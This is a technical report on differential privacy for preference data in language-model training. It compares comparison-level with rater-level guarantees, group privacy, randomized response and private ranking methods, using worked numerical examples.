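# User-level and group privacy when single raters supply many preference labels

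## Comparisons, raters and the unit that a privacy guarantee protects

Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much an algorithm's output can depend on any one unit of its input data. Census offices and technology companies use it when they publish statistics or train models on records about people. It also applies to preference learning, the stage of a language model's training in which raters compare pairs of answers and the model learns to produce the kind they chose. Privacy papers call these raters users, and papers on preference data often call them annotators. A single rater may supply hundreds or thousands of judgments, and several raters may agree beforehand on what to answer. How well a guarantee protects such a rater, and how tightly it limits such a group's influence on the model, depends on what the guarantee counts as one unit.

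### From comparisons to a reward model

A rater sees a prompt and two responses and picks the better one. That choice is a comparison, or preference label. A reward model, usually a neural network, learns from many comparisons to give each response a numerical score, and developers then train the language model to write responses that score well.

The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. If responses i and j have scores uᵢ and uⱼ, the probability that a rater prefers i is

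p(i over j) = exp(uᵢ) / (exp(uᵢ) + exp(uⱼ)).

Dividing the numerator and denominator by exp(uᵢ) shows that the probability depends only on the difference between the scores. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 2 gives 88%. A developer fits the reward model by adjusting the network to make the raters' choices as probable as possible, which means minimising the sum of −log p(chosen over rejected) across all comparisons.

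*ResponseRank* (2025), a paper on learning how strongly people prefer one response to another, likens learning scores from comparisons to logistic regression on score differences. Most pairs have only one yes-or-no label, so an unconstrained model would push the score difference towards infinity to make the observed choice look certain. In practice, the smoothness of neural networks keeps scores finite and extends what the model learns from one pair to similar pairs. A rater's labels therefore also change the scores of responses that the rater never saw.

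Some developers train the language model directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model, most often using Direct Preference Optimization. Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025) show in *RE-PO* that this method's loss can be traced back to the Bradley-Terry formula, so the same question arises of how far one rater can move the result.

### What differential privacy limits

Call two datasets neighbours if they differ in one unit. An algorithm M is (ε, δ)-differentially private, in the standard definition that Steinke and Steinke (2025), in *Privately Estimating Black-Box Statistics*, use, if for all neighbours D and D′ and every set S of possible outputs

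Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

This means that changing one unit can multiply the probability of any outcome by at most e^ε, plus a small allowance δ. The factor is about 1.1 at ε = 0.1 and 148 at ε = 5. The datasets are fixed, and the probabilities come only from random choices inside the algorithm, so a private algorithm has to be random. It can flip each label with some probability (randomized response), add noise during training, or add noise to the final result.

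Dong, Roth and Su (2019), in *Gaussian Differential Privacy*, interpret the definition as a limit on how well an attacker can test whether an output came from D or D′. If δ = 0 and the attacker accepts false alarms 5% of the time, the best possible test at ε = 0.1 detects a real difference at most 5.5% of the time, barely better than the 5% achieved by guessing. The limit rises to 13.6% at ε = 1 and 99.4% at ε = 5.

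The guarantee also holds for anything developers later produce from the output, provided they do not use the original data again. If a reward model is private with respect to the labels, so is the language model they train against it.

### The privacy unit

*How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025), a practical guide to private synthetic data, splits the definition of "neighbour" into two choices. The privacy unit is what counts as a single record, and adjacency is how two datasets may differ in that record.

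For preference data, the natural units to protect are the comparison and the rater. The literature calls comparison-level privacy "item-level" or "example-level" privacy, and rater-level privacy "user-level" privacy. *User-Level Private Learning via Correlated Sampling* (Ghazi, Kumar and Manurangsi, 2021) defines user-level privacy as protection for all the training examples that one user contributed.

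For example, 200 raters might each supply 500 labels, for 100,000 in all. An analyst wants to publish the number of times raters chose the longer of two responses, and adds random noise from a Laplace distribution (a sharply peaked bell shape) with scale 100. The ε of this method is the most that one unit can change the count, divided by the noise scale. One comparison can change the count by 1, so the comparison-level ε is 1/100, or 0.01. One rater can change it by 500, so the rater-level ε is 5, even though the algorithm and its output are the same.

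To bring the rater-level ε down to 0.1, the analyst needs noise of scale 5,000. The average error then rises from 100 labels to 5,000, or from 0.1% of the total to 5%. A reward model is far more complicated than a count, but it involves the same tradeoff between privacy and accuracy.

Comparison-level privacy also gives the weakest protection to the raters who contribute the most labels. In the example, someone who gave five labels has an ε of 0.05 and someone who gave 500 has an ε of 5. Chua, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Privacy Unit! User-Level Differential Privacy for Language Model Fine-Tuning*, give this inequality as their main reason for moving to user-level privacy.

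Learning with user-level privacy requires data from enough people. Ghazi and colleagues proved that, for a broad family of learning problems, a number of users on the order of log(1/δ)/ε is enough, however complicated the problem, if each user supplies enough samples. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.00001, this is about 115 users, ignoring constants that the result doesn't specify. However, the proof assumes that every user's samples come from the same distribution, which isn't true of raters with different tastes.

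Rater-level privacy also requires knowing which labels came from the same rater. The preference sets that Cao and colleagues took from the UltraFeedback collection contain no annotator information, so they had to treat all the labels as the work of one virtual annotator. Where identifiers exist, they usually identify accounts rather than people. Under the guarantee, a person who opens ten accounts counts as ten raters, and is therefore treated here as a bloc, like ten people who choose their labels together.

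### Leaving the dataset and answering differently

Adjacency sounds like a technicality. For raters who may misreport, it changes the numbers by up to a factor of two.

*Differentially Private Semantic Plans for Aggregate Insight Generation* (2026) compares the two common versions of adjacency. Under add-or-remove adjacency, one dataset is the other plus one unit, which at the rater level is all of one person's labels. Under replacement adjacency, the datasets have the same number of units and differ in exactly one. At the rater level, all of one rater's labels are replaced by another set, which may be larger or smaller.

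Dataset builders remove a user-level unit whenever they throw out a careless rater. Tamber, Puri and colleagues (2026) did this for *PrivacyAlign*, a dataset of human judgments about AI agents that leak private details. After a manual review, they deleted low-quality annotators and everything those annotators had written.

A rater who misreports stays in the dataset but gives different answers, which is a replacement. Economists who study strategic reporting define neighbours this way. In the survey by Pai and Roth (2018), *Privacy and Mechanism Design*, two sets of reports are neighbours if they differ in one person's report. Replacement also suits label privacy, which covers only the preference labels and treats prompts and responses as public.

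Under add-or-remove adjacency, replacing a rater's honest labels with false ones takes two steps, removing the honest labels and adding the false ones, and each step can add ε to the privacy loss. Steinke and Steinke therefore count the replacement of one person's data as a distance of two, so a guarantee of (ε, δ) for joining or leaving becomes a guarantee of (2ε, (1 + e^ε)δ) for misreporting.

That is the worst case, and whether an algorithm reaches it depends on how it uses the labels. In the count above, flipping a label changes the total by one, the same as deleting it. If the analyst instead scored each label as +1 or −1 and added the scores, deleting a label would change the sum by one and flipping it would change the sum by two. Gradients, the directions in which training adjusts a model, behave like the second case, since reversing one changes the sum by twice its length.

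*How to DP-fy ML* (2023), an earlier guide to private training, calls replacement guarantees roughly "twice as strong" for the same ε and warns readers to check both the unit and the adjacency before comparing figures. Pradhan and Honkela (2025) support this warning with experiments in *Beyond Membership*, where they used attacks to test how well private training hides an attribute of a record, such as its label. The attacks exceeded the limits that developers would report under add-or-remove adjacency but stayed within the limits computed for replacement. Most implementations use add-or-remove, so readers concerned with labels may need to double the published ε.

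### From one unit to many

What does a guarantee for one unit imply for k units that change together? The answer goes by the name of group privacy. (In information ethics the same phrase refers to something else, the claim that a group as such may have to privacy, over and above the claims of its members.)

The derivation is short. Build a chain of datasets D₀, D₁, …, Dₖ that starts at the original data, ends at the changed data, and alters one unit at each step. Every adjacent pair are neighbours, so the definition applies to each link. After the first link,

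Pr[M(D₀) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D₁) ∈ S] + δ.

Now apply the definition again to the probability on the right:

Pr[M(D₀) ∈ S] ≤ e^(2ε) · Pr[M(D₂) ∈ S] + δ(1 + e^ε).

Each further link multiplies the leading factor by e^ε and adds one more term to the bracket. After k links the factor is e^(kε), and the bracket is the geometric sum 1 + e^ε + … + e^((k−1)ε), which equals (e^(kε) − 1)/(e^ε − 1). A guarantee of (ε, δ) for one unit is therefore a guarantee of

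(kε, δ(e^(kε) − 1)/(e^ε − 1))

for k units. The argument never uses what the units are. *Private Counting of Distinct and k-Occurring Items in Time Windows* (2022) states the bound for any neighbouring relation whatever, and so k may count the comparisons of one rater or the raters in a bloc.

The ε grows in proportion to k, while the δ term grows exponentially. Take a comparison-level guarantee with ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001, values that would look respectable for a single record:

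| Comparisons changed together | ε | δ term |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.00001 |
| 5 | 5 | 0.0009 |
| 10 | 10 | 0.13 |
| 12 | 12 | 0.95 |
| 13 | 13 | 2.6 |

At thirteen comparisons, the δ term exceeds 1 and the guarantee becomes empty. Because no probability exceeds 1, every algorithm then satisfies the inequality, including one that publishes the labels. Tamber and colleagues gave their raters six items per assignment, so a rater would reach thirteen comparisons in the third assignment.

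An empty guarantee does not prove that an algorithm leaks data, because the bound covers every algorithm that satisfies the definition, and a particular one may do better. Chua and colleagues, for instance, use a tighter calculation that works only for one method of private training. Random sampling can also improve the guarantee. *The Cost of Privacy* (2019) contains a version of the lemma for an algorithm that runs on a random sample, where the number of affected records is random. The group bound then applies at any chosen number r, and the probability of exceeding r is added to the δ term. Suppose a learner with a comparison-level ε of 0.01 draws 2,000 labels at random from the pool of 100,000. A given rater's labels turn up ten times on average, and more than 25 times with a probability below 0.00002. Setting r to 25 gives that rater an ε of 0.25 instead of 5, but it adds this small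 probability to δ, and the sampling discards most of the data.

### Two hundred raters, and ten who agree

Now that group privacy is defined, the example can illustrate the two guarantees that this report compares. Both cover replacement of data, so they apply to misreports without doubling the privacy parameter.

| Guarantee | One comparison | One rater (500 labels) | Bloc of ten (5,000 labels) |
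|---|---|---|---|
| ε = 0.01 per comparison | 0.01 | 5 | 50 |
| ε = 0.1 per rater | at most 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 |

For a single rater, the first budget gives a guarantee fifty times weaker than the second, even though its stated ε is ten times smaller. For the bloc, the first budget gives an ε of 50, which allows the probability of an outcome to change by a factor of about 5 × 10²¹. This is effectively no limit, so there is also no useful bound on what the bloc could gain by misreporting. The second gives the bloc an ε of 1, which allows a factor of only 2.7. If both budgets covered add-or-remove instead, the ε values for misreporting would be up to 10 and 100 in the first row and up to 0.2 and 2 in the second.

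The table is for δ = 0. A positive δ weakens the guarantees in the first row further, because the group bound multiplies δ by about 14,700 for one rater and by about 5 × 10²³ for the bloc. Any δ above 2 × 10⁻²⁴ therefore leaves the bloc with no guarantee. In the second row, the multiplier for the bloc is about 16.

The improvement in the table requires more noise. In the counting example, the first guarantee takes noise of scale 100 and the second takes noise of scale 5,000. If the analyst adds the larger noise but calculates ε per comparison, the result is 0.0002, and 500 times that is again 0.1. For a plain count, then, the choice of unit changes only the description of the protection. A method designed around raters can do better when it limits each person's total influence directly, for example by averaging their labels and adding only the average to the sum.

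### Gaussian noise and a faster-growing ε

Private training methods usually add Gaussian noise, which changes the group calculation. Dong and colleagues summarise such a method in one number, μ, the largest shift that one unit can cause in a sum, divided by the standard deviation of the noise. Telling two neighbouring datasets apart is then at least as hard as telling whether a draw came from a normal distribution centred on 0 or one centred on μ, both with standard deviation 1. A group of k units can shift the sum by k times as much as one unit can, so μ becomes exactly kμ.

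The trouble comes in translating back. Dong and colleagues give an exact conversion, in which Φ is the cumulative normal distribution:

δ = Φ(−ε/μ + μ/2) − e^ε · Φ(−ε/μ − μ/2).

At δ = 0.00001, one unit with μ = 0.1 has an ε of about 0.34. Ten such units have μ = 1 and an ε of about 4.4, nearly thirteen times as much. A hundred units have μ = 10 and an ε of about 92, some 270 times as much as one unit. For large μ, ε behaves like μ²/2 plus a multiple of μ, so the squared term dominates. *Concentrated Differential Privacy* (2016) uses a different privacy parameter, ρ, which also grows quadratically, by a factor of k² for a group of k.

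This does not contradict the chain argument, under which ε grows only in proportion to k. For ten units, the chain argument gives an ε of 3.4, lower than the Gaussian formula's 4.4, but δ rises to about 0.0007. For a hundred units, the chain argument gives no guarantee, while the Gaussian formula still gives a valid one, though its ε of 92 is too large to offer meaningful protection.

It is often easier to work with μ directly. Dong and colleagues regard a μ of 0.5 as reasonably private and 1 as borderline. At 3, an attacker can keep the rates of false alarms and misses both down to 7%. If each of the 200 raters has μ = 0.1, a bloc of ten has the borderline value of μ = 1, and a bloc of thirty has μ = 3.

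### How many labels raters supply

Five hundred labels per person is above the averages in public data, though not always by an order of magnitude. In PrivacyAlign, released in 2026, 599 annotators wrote 3,516 annotations, or about six each, which is one assignment. MultiPref, a general preference dataset from 2024, has many more labels per person. *Diverging Preferences* (2024), a study of disagreement between annotators, reports that it has about 10,000 pairs with four annotations each, and Cao and colleagues count 227 people in its training split, which gives roughly 176 labels per person. With ε = 0.01 per comparison, the average PrivacyAlign annotator would have an ε of 0.06 and the average MultiPref annotator one of about 1.8.

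The number of labels on each pair does not determine how many labels each rater supplied. HelpSteer2, the other dataset in *Diverging Preferences*, has 12,000 pairs with three to five annotators each, or between 36,000 and 60,000 labels in total. A few dozen people or several thousand could have produced them.

Averages also obscure the heaviest contributors. In the Enron emails that Chua and colleagues used for training, the median sender wrote 2 records, the mean was 13.2, and the most prolific sender wrote 5,049. In their second dataset, of book summaries, the median book had 28.5 records and the largest had 266. Paid rating work may well be less uneven than office email, since whoever assigns the work can limit how much each rater does. Without such a limit, a record-level ε of 0.01 becomes a user-level ε of 0.02 for the median Enron sender and slightly more than 50 for the heaviest,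 whose guarantee is then comparable to that of the bloc of ten in the example.

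## Flipping each label at random when one rater supplies many

The simplest way to protect heavy contributors is to randomise their labels before training. Randomized response, which Stanley Warner proposed in 1965 for surveys with sensitive questions, records a person's true answer only some of the time and the opposite answer otherwise. It is close to the best a developer can do without seeing the true labels when each rater gives only one, but it destroys most of the information in the labels of raters who give many. How much it destroys depends on whether the guarantee allows a positive δ.

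### One label per rater

With a budget of ε for one comparison, the method records the rater's real choice with probability

k = e^ε / (1 + e^ε) = 1 / (1 + e^(−ε))

and the opposite choice with probability 1 − k. The ratio of k to 1 − k is e^ε, so a recorded label is at most e^ε times as likely under one true choice as under the other. This satisfies the definition of differential privacy with δ = 0. At ε = 3 the method keeps 95.3% of labels, at ε = 1 it keeps 73.1%, and at ε = 0.1 only 52.5%.

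The rater's own device can do the flipping, so the developer never holds the true label. Privacy researchers call this the local model. In the central model, the developer collects the true labels and adds randomness during training.

Flipping biases the data as well as adding noise. Suppose one response leads another by 2 points, so that raters prefer it 88% of the time. After flipping at ε = 1, it wins only about 68% of the recorded comparisons, and an ordinary reward model would learn a lead of only 0.74 points instead of 2. Collecting more labels does not remove this bias.

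Chowdhury, Zhou and Natarajan (2023), in *Differentially Private Reward Estimation with Preference Feedback*, remove the bias by changing the loss. Write ℓ(y) for the usual loss, −log of the probability that the model gives to label y. For a recorded label r, whose opposite is r′, the corrected loss is

k · ℓ(r) − (1 − k) · ℓ(r′).

This works because the corrected loss, averaged over the random flip, has its minimum in the same place as the true loss. If the true label is y and its opposite is y′, the corrected loss is k·ℓ(y) − (1 − k)·ℓ(y′) with probability k, and k·ℓ(y′) − (1 − k)·ℓ(y) with probability 1 − k. In the average, the ℓ(y′) terms cancel, leaving (k² − (1 − k)²)·ℓ(y), or (2k − 1)·ℓ(y), which is the true loss on a smaller scale.

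Recent experiments on language models show how much the correction helps, although the paper reporting them describes the method differently. *Private Direct Preference Optimization for LLM Alignment* (Jiang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) starts from the gradient of Direct Preference Optimization. For a given prompt and pair of responses, the rater's choice affects only one coefficient in that gradient, which is ψ for one choice and ψ − 1 for the other. When the coefficient is ψ, the paper's algorithm, PrivDPO, replaces it with ψ + 1/(e^ε − 1) with probability k and ψ − 1 − 1/(e^ε − 1) otherwise, which averages to ψ.

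PrivDPO, which Jiang and colleagues contrast with flipping labels, is algebraically equivalent to flipping the label, applying the corrected loss and dividing by 2k − 1. Both give the same two coefficients with the same probabilities. The flipping baseline that Jiang and colleagues tested used the uncorrected loss, so the gap between it and PrivDPO shows how much the correction helps. On Anthropic's dialogue preferences, with ε = 1 for the private methods, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model trained with uncorrected flipping ranked 60.3% of test pairs as the raters did, compared with 63.6% for PrivDPO and 64.8% for training without privacy. The bias is clearer in the preferred response's average score lead, which was 0.11 with uncorrected flipping, 0.32 with PrivDPO and 0.39 without privacy.

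The claim of near-optimality comes from theory. Chowdhury and colleagues study a linear reward model, in which a response's score is a weighted sum of d known features. With n raters who give one label each, the error in the weights is at most of order

(e^ε + 1)/(e^ε − 1) · √(d/n),

compared with √(d/n) without privacy. (The error here counts each direction in proportion to how much the data vary along it.) They also prove that every method in the local model has a squared error of at least order d/n + d/((e^ε − 1)²n). The two bounds match up to a constant, provided that the features and weights are bounded.

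With a central method, in which the developer holds the true labels and adds noise once, to the loss function, the extra error from privacy shrinks like 1/(εn) instead of 1/(ε√n). In simulations with five features and 1,000 to 10,000 comparisons, flipping had the largest error, followed by this central method and then training without privacy. Randomized response is therefore near-optimal only if raters don't trust the developer with their answers.

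### Fifty labels from one rater

Suppose a rater gives fifty labels that all reflect the same political leaning, and the method flips each at random with ε = 3. On average, it leaves about 48 of them unchanged. An attacker who counts the recorded labels will learn the leaning almost with certainty, even though each label on its own has a reasonable privacy guarantee.

In *Towards User-level Private Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2025) use group privacy to protect all m of a rater's labels with a total budget of ε. They give each label a budget of ε/m, so the method keeps it unchanged with probability 1/(1 + e^(−ε/m)). At ε = 3 and m = 50, each label has a budget of 0.06 and stays unchanged 51.5% of the time, barely more than the 50% expected from a coin toss.

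Fisher information, a standard measure of how precisely data determine an unknown quantity, puts a number on the loss. If two responses have equal scores, a label that survives with probability k carries (2k − 1)² as much information about the score difference as a noiseless label. If the scores differ, it carries less. Here 2k − 1 equals tanh(ε/2m), where tanh is the hyperbolic tangent, so all of a rater's labels together are worth at most

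m · tanh²(ε/2m)

noiseless labels.

| Labels per rater | Share kept at ε = 3 | Worth in noiseless labels at ε = 3 | Worth at ε = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95.3% | 0.82 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 64.6% | 0.42 | 2.20 |
| 10 | 57.4% | 0.22 | 1.44 |
| 50 | 51.5% | 0.045 | 0.32 |
| 500 | 50.15% | 0.0045 | 0.032 |

At ε = 3, the fifty labels together are worth 0.045 of a noiseless label, against 0.82 for a rater who gives one. A developer would learn about eighteen times as much by picking one of the fifty at random, using the whole privacy budget on it and discarding the rest. At ε = 8, the total rises until a rater gives four labels, then falls. When the number of labels per rater, m, is large, the total is close to ε²/(4m), so doubling the number of labels roughly halves their total worth.

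The error rate follows the same pattern. Zhang and colleagues extend the one-label bound to n raters with m labels each. If the comparisons cover the d features as evenly as possible, the error is of order

1/(e^(ε/m) − 1) · √(d²/(mn)).

The square root shrinks as m grows, because there are more labels. But for large m the first factor is close to m/ε, which grows faster. Multiplying them gives

(1/ε) · √(d²m/n).

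The error therefore rises with the square root of the number of labels per rater. Going from ten labels per rater to fifty multiplies the error bound by 2.2, even though the developer has paid for five times as much data.

Zhang and colleagues' summarization experiment used 1,800 raters with 50 labels each. By the formula above, those 90,000 flipped labels are worth at most 81 noiseless ones at ε = 3 and 574 at ε = 8. At ε = 3, GPT-4 judged summaries from the model trained on flipped labels worse than the starting model's more often than it judged them better. The same was true of every other private method in the comparison, so flipping cannot fully explain the result.

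### What a small δ changes

Dividing the budget by m assumes that the privacy loss of m labels is m times that of one, which is exactly right when δ = 0. Let ε₀ be the budget of each label, and compare two raters who disagree on all m comparisons. The first rater is e^(mε₀) times as likely as the second to produce a record that matches all of the first rater's choices, and no accounting method can reduce that ratio.

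With ε₀ = 0.06 and m = 50, the probability that none of the fifty labels is flipped is about 4 × 10⁻¹⁵. This is far below δ = 0.00001, so a guarantee with that δ does not have to cover such a record.

The typical privacy loss, measured by the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, is much smaller than the maximum. Each unchanged label adds ε₀ to the loss and each flipped label subtracts ε₀. Since almost half of the labels flip, most of these contributions cancel. The total averages about mε₀²/2, with a standard deviation of about √m·ε₀. In the example these are 0.09 and 0.42, while the maximum is 3.

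Advanced composition, a theorem about running several private steps on the same data, makes use of this cancellation. In the version that Zhang and colleagues quote in their appendix, m steps meet a total budget of ε < 1 if each step has a budget of

ε₀ = ε / (2√(2m · ln(2/δ))).

For a fixed ε₀, the total loss then grows roughly as √m instead of in proportion to m, but only while the total is small. For larger totals, the average loss, mε₀²/2, becomes the main term, and it grows in proportion to m.

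Zhang and colleagues use the theorem for the training steps of their own method, AUP-RLHF, which averages each rater's gradients and adds noise during training. They do not apply it to flipped labels. The following derivation does so and is not in their paper. For a small budget per label, the error of flipping is of order

(1/ε₀) · √(d²/(mn)).

The linear rule sets 1/ε₀ to m/ε and gives the published rate. Advanced composition sets 1/ε₀ to 2√(2m · ln(2/δ))/ε instead. The √m in this expression cancels the √m in the denominator, which leaves

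(2√(2 ln(2/δ))/ε) · √(d²/n).

The number of labels per rater has dropped out. Extra labels no longer make the result worse, but they don't improve it either.

That theorem is a general bound with loose constants. At δ = 0.00001 it improves on the linear rule only for raters with more than 97 labels. For independent flips, the binomial distribution gives the exact trade-off, and the benefit starts earlier. The last column below comes from that calculation, or from its normal approximation in the case of 500 labels:

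| Labels per rater | Worth at ε = 3, δ = 0 | Worth at ε = 3, δ = 0.00001 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| 50 | 0.045 | 0.14 |
| 500 | 0.0045 | 0.13 |

With ten labels, the chance that all of them stay unchanged is about 0.4%, far more than δ allows, so the relaxation has almost no benefit. With fifty, the relaxation raises the budget per label from 0.06 to about 0.105 and makes the rater's labels worth three times as much. As the number of labels grows further, a rater's total contribution levels off instead of shrinking towards zero.

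The published experiments held flipping to a considerably stricter privacy standard than AUP-RLHF, with δ = 0 for flipping and δ = 0.00001 for AUP-RLHF. The flips that Zhang and colleagues set to ε = 3 for fifty labels also satisfy a guarantee of about ε = 1.6 at δ = 0.00001. In the summarization task, allowing flipping the same δ would have raised the value of the flipped labels from 81 to roughly 250 noiseless labels at ε = 3, and from 574 to about 1,340 at ε = 8. Only a new experiment could show whether that would change the ranking. AUP-RLHF also came out ahead in the sentiment task, where each rater supplied ten labels and δ makes almost no difference.

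The methods also differ in whom the rater has to trust. Flipping works in the local model, while AUP-RLHF needs the true labels. According to Zhang and colleagues, their error bound is smaller than flipping's by a factor of order m√(n/d). At m = 1 this factor is √(n/d), the advantage Chowdhury and colleagues found for central methods over local ones. Only the remaining factor of m comes from the treatment of heavy raters, and it falls to about √m, ignoring logarithms, if flipping is allowed a nonzero δ.

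Their main conclusion still holds after these corrections. They prove a lower bound on the error of any rater-level private method, and this bound falls as m grows. AUP-RLHF's error also falls with m, while the error from flipping at best stays constant. But the claim that each additional label makes flipping worse is true only for developers who require δ = 0.

### A bloc, and a rater who doesn't flip

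Independent flips also give some protection against raters who choose their labels together. If a bloc of ten raters supplies fifty labels each, flipped at the original budget of 0.06 per label, the linear rule gives the bloc an ε of 30. Treating its labels as 500 independent flips gives an ε of about 6 at δ = 0.00001. The bloc can still multiply the probability of some outcomes by about 400, but this is a real limit compared with the factor of about 10¹³ that an ε of 30 allows.

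The limit holds only if the flips take place. In the local model, a dishonest rater can alter the software and submit the chosen label every time. Because the corrected loss compensates for the expected flips, at a survival rate of 51.5% an unflipped label moves the reward model about 33 times as far as an honest one does on average, for a pair of responses with equal scores. This advantage grows with the amount of noise honest raters accept. A developer can prevent this by flipping the labels centrally, but raters must then hand over their true labels, which removes the main reason to choose randomized response over a more accurate central method.

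### What recent methods count as one unit

Most of the other recent methods considered here aren't designed to provide rater-level privacy. Jiang and colleagues define neighbouring datasets as differing in one flipped preference, so at ε = 1 a rater with fifty labels has a guarantee of ε = 50 with δ = 0. They leave user-level privacy to future work.

The accounting for PrivDPO also adds ε for every further pass over the data, because PrivDPO draws fresh randomness each time. The equivalence with flipping suggests that a developer could instead flip each label once, store the result and reuse it in every pass. Later passes would then add no privacy loss, because they would never use the original label.

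Wu, Thareja and colleagues, in *Offline and Online KL-Regularized RLHF under Differential Privacy*, likewise protect each label separately, in the local model. They study how far a trained policy falls short of the best one when training penalises it for straying from a reference model. For n labels, the shortfall is of order 1/((e^ε − 1)²n), and they prove that no method can improve on this rate. If n raters instead supply m labels each, nm in total, and every label gets a budget of ε/m, the shortfall becomes roughly m/(ε²n), which grows in proportion to the number of labels per rater. A method that is optimal for single labels therefore performs poorly for raters who supply many, if group privacy with δ = 0 is the only way to extend its guarantee to all of a rater's labels.

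Other researchers have instead widened the unit by protecting more of each record. Cho and Sun (2026), in *Privacy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Decoupled Reward Modeling*, protect the prompt, both responses and the label together. They argue that label privacy suits hired annotators, who judge text that others have supplied, but not users whose own conversations become training data. Their example is a 35-year-old software engineer in the Bay Area who asks about medication for early-onset Parkinson's disease. The prompt could identify this person whichever answer they preferred.

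In *Differentially Private Preference Data Synthesis for Large Language Model Alignment*, Gao and Yang (2026) criticise methods that protect only prompts or only labels, because an attacker could infer sensitive attributes from the unprotected part. They include the rater-level method of Zhang and colleagues among those that leave prompts and responses unprotected. Their algorithm learns reward models privately from complete records and uses them to label new responses to public prompts. Developers can reuse the resulting synthetic dataset without further privacy loss.

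Protecting the text can considerably reduce model quality. Jiang and colleagues tried standard private training, which covers the whole record, on the same Qwen model and dialogue data. Even with a loose ε of 16, the trained model ranked only 55% of test pairs correctly, compared with 63.6% for PrivDPO at ε = 1. Gao and Yang report that synthetic data can recover much of the lost quality. At ε = 2, a model trained on their synthetic comparisons had a win rate of 56.5% on Anthropic's dialogue prompts, against 37.0% for fine-tuning on the real data.

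Cho and Sun define neighbouring datasets as differing in a single record, as do Gao and Yang. Both papers' guarantees therefore also weaken for a person who contributes many records, such as a patient who returns for ten conversations about the same illness.

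## Ranking items privately from many comparisons per person

Ranking a fixed list of items, such as twenty language models, is simpler than training a reward model because each item needs only one score. *Optimal Differentially Private Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons* (Cai, Chakraborty and Wang, 2025) analyses this task under both privacy units, calling comparison-level privacy "edge" privacy and rater-level privacy "individual" privacy. Its rater-level method needs noise proportional to the number of labels per rater, but extra labels don't make the ranking worse, whereas they do with randomized response at δ = 0. The accuracy lost to privacy depends mainly on the number of raters.

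Their notation has n items, m raters and L comparisons from each rater.

### One random term in the objective

Without privacy, an analyst would choose the scores u₁, …, uₙ that minimise the usual Bradley-Terry loss, written ℒ(u). Cai and colleagues instead minimise

ℒ(u) + (γ/2) · Σ uᵢ² + Σ wᵢuᵢ,

where each wᵢ is a single draw of Laplace noise with scale λ. The quadratic penalty pulls all scores towards zero, and the random linear term pushes each one up or down. The analyst draws the noise once, solves the problem and publishes the scores. This technique is called objective perturbation, and *Differentially Private Empirical Risk Minimization* (2009) credits it to Chaudhuri and Monteleoni.

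At the minimum, every slope is zero. The slope of ℒ with respect to uᵢ is the number of wins the scores predict for item i minus its actual number of wins, Nᵢ. The published scores therefore satisfy

(predicted wins of i) + γuᵢ = Nᵢ − wᵢ.

For a given dataset, exactly one set of noise values produces any particular scores. Replacing one comparison with a comparison on another pair changes the noise values needed for the same scores by at most 4 in total. Under Laplace noise, this changes their probability density by a factor of at most e^(4/λ), or e^(ε/2) if λ = 8/ε.

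The penalty accounts for the other half of the budget. The density of the published scores also depends on the curvature of the objective, which determines how far the scores move when the noise changes. Where ℒ is nearly flat, one comparison can change the curvature by a large proportion. The penalty prevents this by keeping the curvature at γ or more. With γ = 1/ε, one comparison changes this part of the density by a factor of at most 1 + ε/2, which is below e^(ε/2). *Quadratic Objective Perturbation* (2026) gives a similar reason for the penalty, which is that the problem needs a fixed quadratic term for stability because a random linear term can move the minimum a long way.

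At the rater level, L comparisons change together. The noise values can then shift by 4L, so λ rises to 8L/ε, and Cai and colleagues' formula for the penalty gives γ = 2L/ε. The comparison-level method would add the same noise if it used a budget of ε/L per comparison, as group privacy requires.

The proof implies a stronger guarantee than the paper states for raters who keep their assigned pairs and change only their answers. Changing the answers shifts the noise values by at most 2L, and the curvature does not depend on which item won. The ε for these raters is therefore a quarter of the stated one.

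### Sampling error and the cost of privacy

Cai and colleagues bound the largest error in any score. Leaving out constants, and with p as the probability that the comparison-level data include a given pair, the bounds are:

| Privacy unit | Sampling error | Cost of privacy |
|---|---|---|
| One comparison | √(log n/(np)) | log n/(npε) |
| One rater | √(n log n/m) | n log n/(mε) |

The error falls with the number of items in the first row and rises in the second. This difference comes mostly from how Cai and colleagues set up the data, though they take it as a sign of "fundamentally different statistical costs". In the comparison-level model, more items bring more comparisons, while in the rater-level model a fixed total of mL comparisons is spread over more items. The sampling errors, which don't depend on privacy, show the same pattern.

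Holding the number of comparisons per item, d, fixed is more informative. Privacy then adds error of order log n/(dε) when protecting one comparison and L · log n/(dε) when protecting one rater. In the rater-level model, d is 2mL/n, so L cancels and the second term becomes n log n/(2mε). Additional labels from the same raters therefore reduce the sampling error but not the error added by privacy.

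This calculation goes beyond the published theorem, which treats L as a constant. The proof ends with a looser bound that grows in proportion to L.

The lower bounds come from a group privacy argument. Cai and colleagues construct many candidate rankings in which each top item beats each lower item with probability 1/2 + Δ. If data from two candidates typically differ in only a few units, group privacy limits how much a private algorithm's output can differ between them. Below a certain Δ, every private algorithm has at least a 10% chance of choosing the wrong top items for some candidate. This also holds when δ is positive but sufficiently small, so allowing such a δ does not improve the rate.

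The upper and lower bounds match only when L is a constant. Tracking L through the proof gives a lower bound of n log n/(mLε) on the privacy term, which is L times smaller than the term calculated above. At L = 500 the gap is a factor of 500, so the result doesn't establish that the method is optimal for raters who supply many comparisons. The lower bound of Zhang and colleagues, which also falls as raters supply more labels, doesn't rule out a better method either.

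The cost of privacy exceeds the sampling error when m is below roughly L · n · log n/(2ε²). For twenty items, the thresholds are:

| Labels per rater | ε = 1 | ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 150 raters | 15,000 raters |
| 500 | 15,000 raters | 1.5 million raters |

These figures are orders of magnitude, since the formula omits constants. The threshold rises with L because the sampling error shrinks while the error added by privacy stays the same.

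Suppose the 200 raters in the running example, with 500 labels each, compare twenty language models. Each model takes part in 10,000 comparisons, and without privacy its score would have a typical error of about 0.02. With ε = 0.01 per comparison, the noise adds an error of about 0.3. With ε = 0.1 per rater, the noise adds about 3 and the penalty shrinks the true differences to a fifth of their size, so even a lead of 2 (an 88% win rate) would be too small to detect.

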